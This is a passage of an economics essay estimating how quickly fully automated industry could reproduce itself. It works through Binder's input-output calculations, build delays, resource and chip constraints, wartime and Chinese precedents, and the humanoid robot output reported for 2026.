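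The usual reply is that AI companies don't have to wait for old organisations to change. A new firm could have AI managers from its first day, hire people for the physical work, and buy a badly run factory, keeping the machines but changing the working practices. American retail offers a good precedent. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all the growth in retail labour productivity in the 1990s came from new, more productive stores replacing old ones. But that took a decade, and chains such as Walmart built many of their stores from scratch.

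New firms can enter fastest in fields like software, design and bookkeeping, where customers can switch easily and firms don't need a licence. Entry is slower in health care, which makes up nearly a fifth of the US economy. A new company's drugs must go through the same trials as an established company's, and many states require official permission to open a hospital. An AI-run firm could prepare its applications in an afternoon but would still have to wait for regulators to decide on them.

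## How fast fully automated industry could reproduce itself

Most of the limits in the previous section exist because factories can make more machines but not more workers. If AI could do all the office work and robots all the physical work, factories could make their own workforce too. Output could then keep growing for as long as industry had materials and energy, at a rate that depended on how quickly industry could copy its own equipment. The fastest possible rate, reached when all output goes into making more equipment, is called the self-reproduction rate.

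### An economy with two industries

Suppose an automated economy has only a steelworks and a machine works. Each year the machine works turns 50 units of steel into 100 units of machines. It needs 100 units of machines to do this, and the steelworks needs another 100 to supply the steel, so the economy has 200 in use. A tenth of them wear out each year, so 20 of the 100 new units are replacements. The other 80 add to the stock of 200, so the economy grows by 40% a year.

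The new machines have to be split equally between the two plants, or one of them will soon be short of steel or customers. The table shows how the result changes under other conditions.

| Condition | Machines in use | Replacements | Additions | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 200 | 20 | 80 | 40% |
| Plants run twice as many hours | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| The same, but machines wear out twice as fast | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
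| Plants also need 20 units of robots | 220 | 22 | 78 | 35% |
| Households take 40 of the new machines | 200 | 20 | 40 | 20% |

Running the plants for longer has the largest effect, because each machine then makes more machines before it wears out.

With many industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

where x lists the yearly output of every industry and g is the growth rate. For each unit of yearly output, A gives the materials and services that an industry uses up, D the equipment it has to replace, and B the equipment and buildings it needs in place. The self-reproduction rate is the largest g that satisfies the equation.

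John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the rate at which industry could reproduce itself. The data for the calculation come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to AI Frontiers.

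### Binder's calculation for the United States

The yearly doubling mentioned at the start comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an essay by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder solved the equation for 398 American industries, using government tables for 2017 and keeping that year's production methods. The capital totals about $34 trillion and includes roads, water systems and public power plants as well as private equipment and buildings.

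If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, output could grow at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year and double in 14 months. It would double in 10 months if plants ran day and night, as in wartime, but still stopped for maintenance, which the US Census Bureau calls emergency utilisation. If no machine ever stopped, it would double in six months. Binder expects the doubling time of an automated economy to be between six and 10 months.

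Labour would still cost a little, because robots and computers have to replace the workers. Binder assumes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 to make, about the price of a cheap car. If it works nearly all the time in place of people who earn $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

The assumption about compute is weaker. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that a million billion operations a second may be enough to match a human brain, with a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. That is about a quarter of an H100 for each AI worker. The OpenAI spending figures discussed earlier imply about 18 H100s per agent, which would cost $42 an hour to rent, more than the human wage in Binder's example. If robots and compute both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, output at emergency utilisation still doubles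 in 18 months. But 18 H100s per agent is about 70 times Binder's figure, so the calculation depends on AI being much cheaper to run than today's research agents. This seems likely, since the cost of a given level of ability has been falling quickly and loading a lorry may take far less compute than AI research.

The next table adds Binder's other corrections one at a time, with growth rates converted to months per doubling.

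| Added to the calculation | Present hours | Emergency utilisation | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and compute | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Build times | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Consumption makes the largest difference. The last row uses a standard formula for dividing output between the present and the future, (g − ρ)/η, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's results correspond to an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 10% a year. That discount rate is high, but it might suit a dangerous period in which people doubt they will live to enjoy the returns. With a ρ of 1% a year, output at emergency utilisation would double in a little under two years.

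Some readers of the essay asked who would buy all this output. Binder answers that countries and companies compete, so those that consume less soon overtake the others. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year but one consumed half of its additional output, the other would be more than twice its size after two years. There is also plenty of unmet demand. AI Frontiers estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take over ten times today's physical output. The readers' doubt is still a good reason to treat the fastest rates as limits, because reaching them would require people to choose to consume very little of what their factories make.

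An economy growing this fast would have a very different mix of industries from today's. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, construction 20% compared with 5%, and primary metals 7% compared with 0.6%. Robots account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. Shifting to this mix would take several years.

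The result doesn't depend much on American data. Using coarser tables for 18 rich countries, Binder finds that output with free labour would double in about 16 months on average, with Germany slowest at 21 months. (The average leaves out Ireland and Britain, where the data are distorted.)

### Metals and fuel

Faster growth means mining poorer ore. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take about as much again, or 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates that this would reduce the grade to 0.37% and increase the capital needed per tonne by 40%. With ten times today's stock, the grade would be around 0.15%, close to the level below which copper no longer forms separate grains in the rock and extracting it takes at least 100 times as much energy.

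Copper shortages would not stop growth early on, because aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Iron, which an industrial economy needs in far larger quantities, is plentiful. In Binder's model, poorer ores of all kinds reduce the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77.

Oil is a tighter limit. About 1.5 trillion barrels remain, roughly as much as people have already extracted. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would use 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would need at least 2.5 trillion. Gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning that much of either would severely damage the climate.

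An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because clean power needs more equipment. Binder finds that output doubles in about 17 months with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, compared with 11 months with fossil fuels. These estimates use the costs expected in 2030 and leave out build times and consumption.

Binder's main results account for costlier mining and the switch to clean power by doubling the capital that mining and drilling need. This lengthens the doubling time by only about a month, which is too little. Binder's separate results for nuclear and solar suggest an increase of six or seven months. In a later article for AI Frontiers, Binder writes that an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

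Relying on solar power could slow growth further, since four hours of battery storage won't last a night. In Binder's model, four hours of storage adds about six months to the doubling time. If each additional four hours added another six months, 16 hours of storage would bring the doubling time to about three years. Factories that stopped at night would need fewer batteries, but would lose the benefit of running around the clock. A mixture of nuclear, wind and solar would probably allow faster growth than solar alone.

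### What build time does to growth

Suppose each unit of working capital produces a units of new capital a year, but new capital takes T years to start working. The capital that starts work today was therefore made by the smaller stock of T years ago:

$$\frac{dK(t)}{dt} = a\,K(t-T)$$

If the stock grows at a steady continuous rate r, then it was smaller by a factor of e^(−rT) when that capital was made. Substituting this into the equation gives

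$$r = a\,e^{-rT}$$

With a = 1 and no delay, r is 1, so the stock doubles in 0.69 years. With a one-year delay, r = e^(−r), so r is about 0.57. The table gives doubling times in years for several values of a and T.

| New capital per unit per year (a) | No delay | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

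The time it takes to build capital does not set a minimum doubling time. When a is 10 and capital takes a year to build, the stock doubles in under five months, because many projects are always under way at once. But build time matters more as industry becomes more productive. Making capital ten times as productive cuts the doubling time by a factor of 10 if capital can be built instantly, but only by a factor of 2.6 if it takes two years to build.

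T is usually shorter than the construction time because builders use some materials on the first day and others just before the end. On average, each part waits about half the construction period. In the results above, Binder assumed average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. If the waits were instead six months for equipment and two years for buildings, output at emergency utilisation would still double in about 18 months, before accounting for costlier mining. A two-year average wait corresponds to four years of construction, which is longer than nearly all factories take to build.

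Epoch AI's lead-time argument reached a different result because its investors build in separate rounds, whereas Binder's economy reinvests all the time.

### Cheap machines and old methods

Rapid growth also changes which machines are worth building. If an economy can grow at 60% a year, investments should be judged at a 60% interest rate, because money spent on one machine could have grown that fast elsewhere. Suppose a durable machine costs 100 and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one does the same work, costs 70 and lasts 10. The flimsier machine is the better choice at that rate, because the 30 saved would grow to about 77 in two years, enough to buy a replacement long before it is needed.

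| Machine | Price | Life (years) | Yearly cost at 5% interest | Yearly cost at 60% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable | 100 | 30 | 6.4 | 60 |
| Cheap | 70 | 10 | 8.9 | 42 |

The durable machine is the better choice at today's interest rates, but the cheap one is much better at 60%, because interest makes up nearly all the cost and the extra 20 years of service are worth almost nothing. The economy would be about 400 times larger by the time the cheap machine wore out, so replacing the machine would be a trivial expense. The long service lives that slow the spread of new technology today would therefore be a poor use of resources in an economy growing this fast.

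Binder has extended the calculation by letting production methods adapt to cheap robot labour, using only methods that industry uses now or has used in the past. Four changes raise the growth rate:

- Firms stop building offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human staff need.
- Average plants catch up part of the way with the best ones.
- Builders make equipment cheaper and less durable.
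- Firms use more robots and less specialised machinery, since a robot costs only about 8% of the wage of the person it replaces.

Binder then added methods from earlier American input-output tables, going back to 1947. A steel mill of that time might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it needed less machinery per tonne of steel. Such methods became uneconomic as wages rose, but they would make sense again if labour were nearly free. With free labour, the economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as today's.

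| Production methods (emergency utilisation, fast construction) | Growth rate per year | Months to double |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 |
| Without offices and other things for staff | 0.88 | 9 |
| With all four changes | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 |
| With older methods and the first three changes | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 |

Binder's central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months, assuming no consumption. With the same consumption formula as before, the doubling time becomes roughly 7 to 14 months.

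The nine-month figure is the most secure, because an automated factory doesn't need offices. The shorter ones rest on much weaker evidence. Binder's upper estimates of how much builders could cut the cost of each kind of equipment came from the AI model Claude, not from measurements. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across decades. Binder also didn't recalculate the demand for metals and fuel under these methods.

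### Robots that double every year

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates, using two methods, that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years.

The first estimate compares the value manufacturers add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, so they would need about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the estimate to a year or less. The method is a simpler version of Binder's calculation, and Binder was one of two people who suggested it to them, so its agreement with Binder's result is not independent confirmation.

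The second method estimates how long a robot would take to do enough work to cover its own cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, enough to cover a construction cost of $100,000 in five months. But the $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes the robot. If robots doubled every few months, new factories would also have to be built in weeks. After correcting for this and for cheaper office work, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year. They trust this method less, and their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

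Robots could multiply faster than the rest of industry for a while, because carmakers and other manufacturers could convert existing plants to make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think a doubling time of months is possible if factory construction isn't a bottleneck. Growth would slow once there were no more plants to convert.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up, because costs tend to fall as an industry's cumulative production rises, a pattern called an experience curve. In the industries they review, costs usually halved after one to ten doublings of cumulative production, and for the US economy as a whole it took about three. They expect robot costs to halve after one to five doublings. They reason that when robots cost half as much to make, the same resources can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

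If the number of robots doubled every year, a thousandfold increase would take ten years. If the growth rate instead started at that level and doubled after every five doublings of the number of robots, the increase would take seven and a half years. It would take about five and a half years if the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and two years if it doubled after every one.

These figures are probably too fast, because they ignore build time. In the lag equation, if a starts at 1 and construction takes a year, doubling capital's productivity raises the growth rate by only half. The experience curves also come from industries that mostly took much longer than a year to double, which gave research elsewhere time to lower their costs too. If each doubling took only months, costs might fall less per doubling. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued instead that a superintelligent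 AI might learn more from each doubling than people do. Davidson and Hadshar themselves warn that robots could get cheap quickly while some other necessary equipment did not, and that equipment would then limit growth.

They take the eventual limit from biology, and think machines might one day double in days or weeks because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Another reader objected that solar-powered factories would take longer, because they need energy to make their panels. Binder has since estimated that a solar power system could double in between ten days and a month if robot labour were abundant and the panels were built to last only a year. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. In Binder's model, solar power currently takes over a year and a half to produce enough to replace itself.

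### If people still do some of the work

All of these estimates assume full automation. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth theory by the economists Trammell and Korinek, concludes much as Binder does that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if AI did no research. Under partial automation, the weak links described by Jones and Tonetti make growth accelerate much more slowly.

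Binder replies in AI Frontiers that a few remaining human tasks would not limit growth for some time. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. At 14 months per doubling, that would take about five years. If people had to do one task in five, labour would run short in less than three years.

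The reply assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. This is reasonable if the jobs are cleaning or packing, but not if they are repairing lithography machines, because it would take years to train twenty times as many technicians. Binder's case is helped, though, by the fact that only the industries that make and run capital goods have to be automated, since whether AI can replace teachers or babysitters doesn't affect how fast factories can multiply.

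*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about the calculation. A forum user who reposted it commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but establishes "very little about its likelihood". Binder largely agrees and writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen.

### Chips hidden in an average

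Binder had data on what each of the 398 industries buys, but data on how much capital they use for only about 70 broad groups. Binder therefore assigned chip plants the average capital use of all computer and electronics makers, although chip plants are among the most expensive factories in the world. In the comments under the post, Binder argued that chipmaking could expand despite its long lead times, but then conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

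Cost alone is unlikely to prevent rapid growth. If capital in chip plants took two and a half years on average to start producing, a growth rate of 0.59 a year would make that capital about 4.4 times as expensive. But data centres are only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing scenario, and the economy still doubles in 18 months in the scenario where robots and compute cost ten times as much.

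A harder problem is that chipmakers might be unable to expand that quickly, however much they spent. In Binder's model economy, every industry grows at the same rate, so ASML would have to increase its output by about 80% a year, compared with the 30% it plans for 2027. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* also argues that even a perfect AI would have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail. An input-output table covers prices and quantities but not the time it takes to learn a difficult process.

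Another reader suggested getting around this by using older types of chip that don't need ASML's most advanced machines. These would need more electricity and hardware to do the same work, but an economy that could afford compute at ten times the cost might accept that. Chips therefore seem more likely to slow the first few doublings than to prevent them.

### Queues and permits

Binder's build times include only the time it takes to make, move and install things. A large transformer counts as three months of work, though American buyers in 2025 waited about two and a half years for one. Leaving out the wait is reasonable for an economy that is already growing steadily, because its transformer factories expand as fast as demand, but not for a sudden boom, when orders rise much faster than factories can expand.

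In the calculations with reoptimised methods and fast construction, Binder also assumes that permits and other regulation take no time. Waiting for a permit costs less than spending the same time on construction, because the developer has not yet spent much on steel or machinery. But developers would have to apply far ahead of demand. If approval took three years and industry grew at 0.59 a year, the projects awaiting approval at any time would have about five times the capacity of everything already running. Few developers would plan on that scale unless they were sure growth would continue, and regulators would have to handle 80% more applications every year.

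*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that slow permitting wouldn't last, because it would put a country at a large economic and military disadvantage. If even one country waived its permits and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

This argument is strongest for a country that already makes nearly everything it needs. Binder's model treats the United States as an economy without foreign trade, but the country imports its EUV machines from the Netherlands, most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, and most of its large transformers. A smaller country would depend on imports even more. If the countries supplying it kept their permit requirements and grew at their usual pace, or refused to sell, it would have to learn to make those goods itself before it could double its industry every year.

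## How long the changeover from today's economy would take

Even a country that could make everything it needed would not double its industry in the first year, because most of its factories make consumer goods. Suppose a country has 100 machines. Ninety make consumer goods, and the other ten each make one new machine every two years. If all 100 made machines, the stock would grow by 50% a year. But if consumption stays the same, only the ten can add to the stock at first, and each new machine then joins them in making more. The table leaves out wear on the machines.

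| Year | Machines that make machines | All machines | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 23 | 113 | 10% |
| 4 | 51 | 141 | 18% |
| 6 | 114 | 204 | 28% |
| 8 | 256 | 346 | 37% |
| 10 | 577 | 667 | 43% |

The stock takes about six years to double the first time, two and a half the second time and two the third.

The United States is in a similar position. If its industries had the fastest-growing mix in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, today's machinery output could support an economy only about a sixteenth the size of the present one. Today's output of primary metals could support an economy an eleventh the size, and today's construction output one about a quarter the size. Binder warns against taking the underlying shares of output too literally, because prices would change a lot, but the machinery shortage is far too large for that to matter much.

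### An automated sector that starts from nothing

Binder's simplest model of the changeover has a group of investors who build factories staffed entirely by robots. Each year they put in a share s of the country's output Y, and the automated sector also reinvests everything it makes. If its capital is K and its self-reproduction rate is r, then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = rK + sY$$

Starting with no automated capital, and treating the old economy as constant, the solution is

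$$K(t) = \frac{sY}{r}\left(e^{rt} - 1\right)$$

Total output has doubled once the automated sector makes as much as the old economy does. If it takes k dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, that happens when K = kY, so the time to double is

$$T = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(1 + \frac{rk}{s}\right)$$

The next table gives T in years for a k of 3, which is roughly right for the United States.

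| Share of output invested | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Binder treats 13% of GDP as a rough upper limit. American private investment is about 18% of GDP, but only 13% goes into buildings and equipment. An automated sector would also have little use for most of what the rest of the economy makes.

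The investment share has a limited effect on the wait because the sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output. Cutting outside investment to a tenth adds at most (ln 10)/r years, the time the sector takes to grow tenfold by itself, which is just under four years when r is 0.6. Investing 0.1% of American output would take about $30 billion a year, roughly 4% of what Arnold expected the 14 largest data centre operators to spend in 2026. A few determined companies could therefore start the process without a national programme, but only if robots could already do all the work.

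The model also assumes that investors can turn their money into whatever machines they want. That is reasonable when they spend $30 billion a year, but machinery makers couldn't supply them if they tried to spend 13% of national output, or about $4 trillion a year.

### Seventy-one industries

To deal with that problem, Binder built a second model that divides the American economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed capacity. The planner can leave a factory idle if its products aren't worth the materials, but has to keep supplying households with everything they consume today. Net exports and 2017 production methods also stay fixed.

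The planner aims for the largest possible economy at the end of the period, with industries in the fastest-growing mix. A different aim would barely change the plan's early years. To make as many shoes as possible in 20 years, the planner would still start with machinery and steel, and build shoe factories only near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey does best to join the fast road early and leave it close to the destination.

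Machinery and primary metals double within months, because the country makes so little of either and can devote nearly all the extra output to making more. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which include gas distribution and water as well as electricity, are the slowest of the essential industries. Energy production is already a large part of the economy, so little can be diverted from other uses, and each extra unit needs a lot of capital. Binder uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry needs energy.

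| Conditions | Years until energy output is 2 times today's | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and compute at Binder's prices, present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| The same prices, emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At emergency utilisation, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy is growing at almost the model's maximum rate, a doubling every 12 months. The cost of robots hardly affects the timing, but running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling by nearly two years.

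No real economy has such a planner. In Binder's account for AI Frontiers, investors would start by outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise, idle factories would reopen, and factory employment might increase, at least while the boom lasted. High prices would direct investment to whatever was scarcest, as the planner does, but only after a shortage appeared. This model, like Binder's 398-industry calculation, could also fail to show a shortage of chips.

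### Construction delays and saving

These results assume that new capital works as soon as someone pays for it. Binder also tried adding a delay between paying for capital and being able to use it, and a limit on how much of its income the country saves. The table gives the years until energy output doubles at emergency utilisation, with the time until it quadruples in brackets.

| Share of income saved | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
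|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

Raising the saving rate above about 70% makes no difference, because the industries that make capital goods can't absorb the money any faster. At a 20% saving rate, close to what the American private sector invests now, energy output would still double in under six years if there were no delay.

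Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. This estimate assumes that robot crews working day and night could cut the average delay to between 0.3 and 0.5 years. A one-year delay better describes power stations today, since it corresponds to about two years of construction, but it excludes the permits and queues that extend the typical American wait to about five years.

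Saving half of national income would also be a big change for Americans. In the version of the model with no limit on saving, the saving rate passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, while living standards stay the same. Binder doesn't expect any country to accept that for long. Consumption can't rise immediately in the model because several industries already sell all their surplus to households and would have to expand first.

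### Why dismantling existing capital doesn't help much

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and infrastructure. Much of it is in houses, shops, offices and hospitals, and a fast-growing industrial economy would need fewer of these. Binder let the planner demolish some of this capital and recover part of its value. Reusing a closed car factory's building, for example, saves the construction industry from putting up a new one.

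Even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of the value of existing capital, energy output doubles at most a few months sooner. People are still using most of that capital, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards, and houses can't be converted into turbine factories.

Postponing purchases of cars, refrigerators and other durable goods would also have a negligible effect, according to Binder, who puts these goods at less than 2% of consumption. That seems low, since official figures put durable goods at over a tenth of American household spending, although those figures include imports and shops' margins. Car plants are also unusually easy to convert into robot plants, which an average value for recovered capital doesn't reflect. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) note that Ford converted a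 large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, whereas a new Western factory usually takes two years or more. Conversion could give robot production an early start, but it would not increase the energy supply.

### Wartime America

The best-known case of rapid industrial conversion is the United States in the Second World War. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Denain and Rivière calculate that fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. For tanks, the rate rose from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold.

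Much of what the American switch to war production required was already in place. The car industry built nearly 5 million vehicles in 1941, then stopped making cars for civilians in February 1942 and used its plants and engineers for military work. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, so factories could add shifts. New plants took longer. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941, completed the first aircraft there in the autumn of 1942 and reached a rate of about one an hour in 1944.

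Synthetic rubber is a better guide to starting an industry almost from nothing. Output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to over 750,000 in 1944. Denain and Rivière point out that building the industry took four years even with government money and wartime urgency.

The basic industries grew far less than the weapons factories. Steel output rose by only about a third between 1940 and 1944, and utilities generated about 60% more electricity with roughly a quarter more generating capacity. The country made 16 times as many aircraft mostly by using its metal and power differently. In Binder's model, too, industries that start small multiply quickly and energy lags behind. The wartime record also suggests that the 2.4-year doubling is optimistic, since a mobilised country that ran its power stations much harder still fell well short of doubling its electricity in four years.

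The wartime comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect, because weapons don't add to an economy's capacity to produce. Total American output still grew by about three quarters in those four years, even though much of it went into weapons and the armed forces took millions of workers. An automated economy could put the same effort into machine tools and power stations, and it would not run out of workers. However, it might start with less idle capacity.

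### China's fastest expansions

China provides the best evidence that energy supply can double in about five years. It generated about 1,650 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2002 and 3,280 in 2007. Its steel output roughly doubled in the three years to 2005. China was investing around 40% of its GDP at the time, far more than the United States does now. Millions of workers were also leaving farms for factories and construction sites, and China could buy or copy foreign designs.

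China's newer industries have grown faster by building on older ones. Chinese factories made about 1.4 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars in 2020 and about 7 million in 2022, but China was already the world's largest carmaker. Its solar capacity more than doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, using panels from factories that had been expanding for two decades.

Binder's forecast for growth in US electricity generation is therefore close to what China has achieved in percentage terms, but much larger in absolute terms. The United States generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year. Doubling that in 4.3 years would mean increasing annual output by about 1,000 terawatt-hours each year, compared with the roughly 600 that China added in 2024. In the model this is possible because machinery and construction expand first. The United States would have to do in a year or two what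 took China decades, but it would have robots to do the work.

China would probably need less time for the changeover. It makes more than ten times as much steel as the United States and still invests about 40% of its output. In a reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reported finding no reliable data on China but expected a somewhat higher maximum growth rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

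### What robots could do in late 2026

All of Binder's timelines begin when AI and robots can do every job, and the robots of late 2026 are far from that. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), manufacturers shipped over 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year. More than 60% were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, while about 4,000 robots went to manufacturing (13%) and logistics (5%). Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter, but that most of the growth came from robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops.

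Some humanoids work in factories. The largest manufacturer, AgiBot, has robots on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Another company's robots passed an acceptance test on a production line at the battery maker CATL in March. AI Frontiers notes that AI-controlled arms with simple grippers can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These are repetitive jobs in prepared surroundings, and grasping unfamiliar objects is still hard. Drives & Controls (2026) lists the software for grasping among the main bottlenecks, and reports that even Goldman Sachs, which is optimistic about humanoids, concedes that nobody has yet proved general-purpose ones viable.

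Price is a smaller obstacle. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot's co-founder put the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at close to $300 million. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in that time, so it earned at most about $31,000 for each. That is almost exactly what Binder assumes a robot will cost to make. But many of AgiBot's robots are small models for entertainment, and a robot that could replace a factory worker might need much better hands.

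The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoid robots in the first half of the year (GDN Online, 2026), while a Chinese industry body counted over 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). Both numbers are far below the 20 million robots that Binder's model reaches around its fourth year.

### Whether factories could make enough robots

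Denain and Rivière estimated how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed demand would jump at the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in the West, so much of 2028 would pass before production rose sharply.

The scarcest parts in humanoid robots are reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Each robot needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year, and Denain and Rivière's reference robot uses six, so present output could support at most 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. They think a rushed expansion could plausibly raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, which gives the often-quoted range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. That expansion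 may be hard to achieve because, according to Drives & Controls, some components need precision grinding machines that are themselves in short supply. Hands as complex as those on Tesla's robot could also triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

The 5 to 15 million figure is a limit set by one component. Denain and Rivière think actual production of 1.5 to 3 million a year at the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and up to 120,000 to run them, which isn't many for the world economy.

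Binder uses the range of 5 to 15 million as a check on the model and finds the two broadly comparable, but they agree only if production goes well. If output rose steadily to 7.5 million a year by the end of 2030 and doubled again in 2031, factories would have made about 17 million humanoids in the four years after the jump in demand. If output reached only 2 million a year by the end of 2030, the total would be about 5 million. Denain and Rivière's estimate also covers the whole world, while Binder's 20 million robots are in the United States. Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026.

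A shortage of humanoids might not delay the changeover much. Binder's robots could be arms on a production line or driverless excavators, which need fewer scarce parts. People could also staff the new factories until there were enough robots. Denain and Rivière left out robots that help build other robots, which would raise production after the first few waves.

### Investment made before full automation

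Binder's model starts from the economy of 2017, with almost no robots and no projects under way. As a result, when it includes a six-month construction delay, no new capital arrives in the first six months. A real economy would already have half-finished factories and power stations when full automation became possible, and companies that expected it would have started more of them.

The simple model can show how much such a head start is worth. If investors already own automated capital worth k₀ years of national output, the time to double becomes

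$$T = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{rk + s}{rk_0 + s}\right)$$

The table uses an r of 0.6 and a k of 3, as before.

| Automated capital at the start | Years to double, investing 13% of output | Years to double, investing 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 8.7 |
| 3% of a year's output | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.8 |

For the United States, 10% of a year's output is about $3 trillion. Starting with that much automated capital would shorten the changeover by about eight months if the country then invested heavily, and by more than three years if it invested little.

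Most of the money now going into AI buys data centres, which are a tiny part of Binder's fastest-growing economy, so it would speed the changeover less than its size suggests. The power stations and equipment factories that the AI boom is paying for matter more, because energy is the slowest essential industry to expand. GE Vernova's plan to make 50% more turbines by 2030 would help an automated economy as much as it helps data centres. Converting car plants early would also help. Tesla is already converting one in California to make its Optimus robot, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

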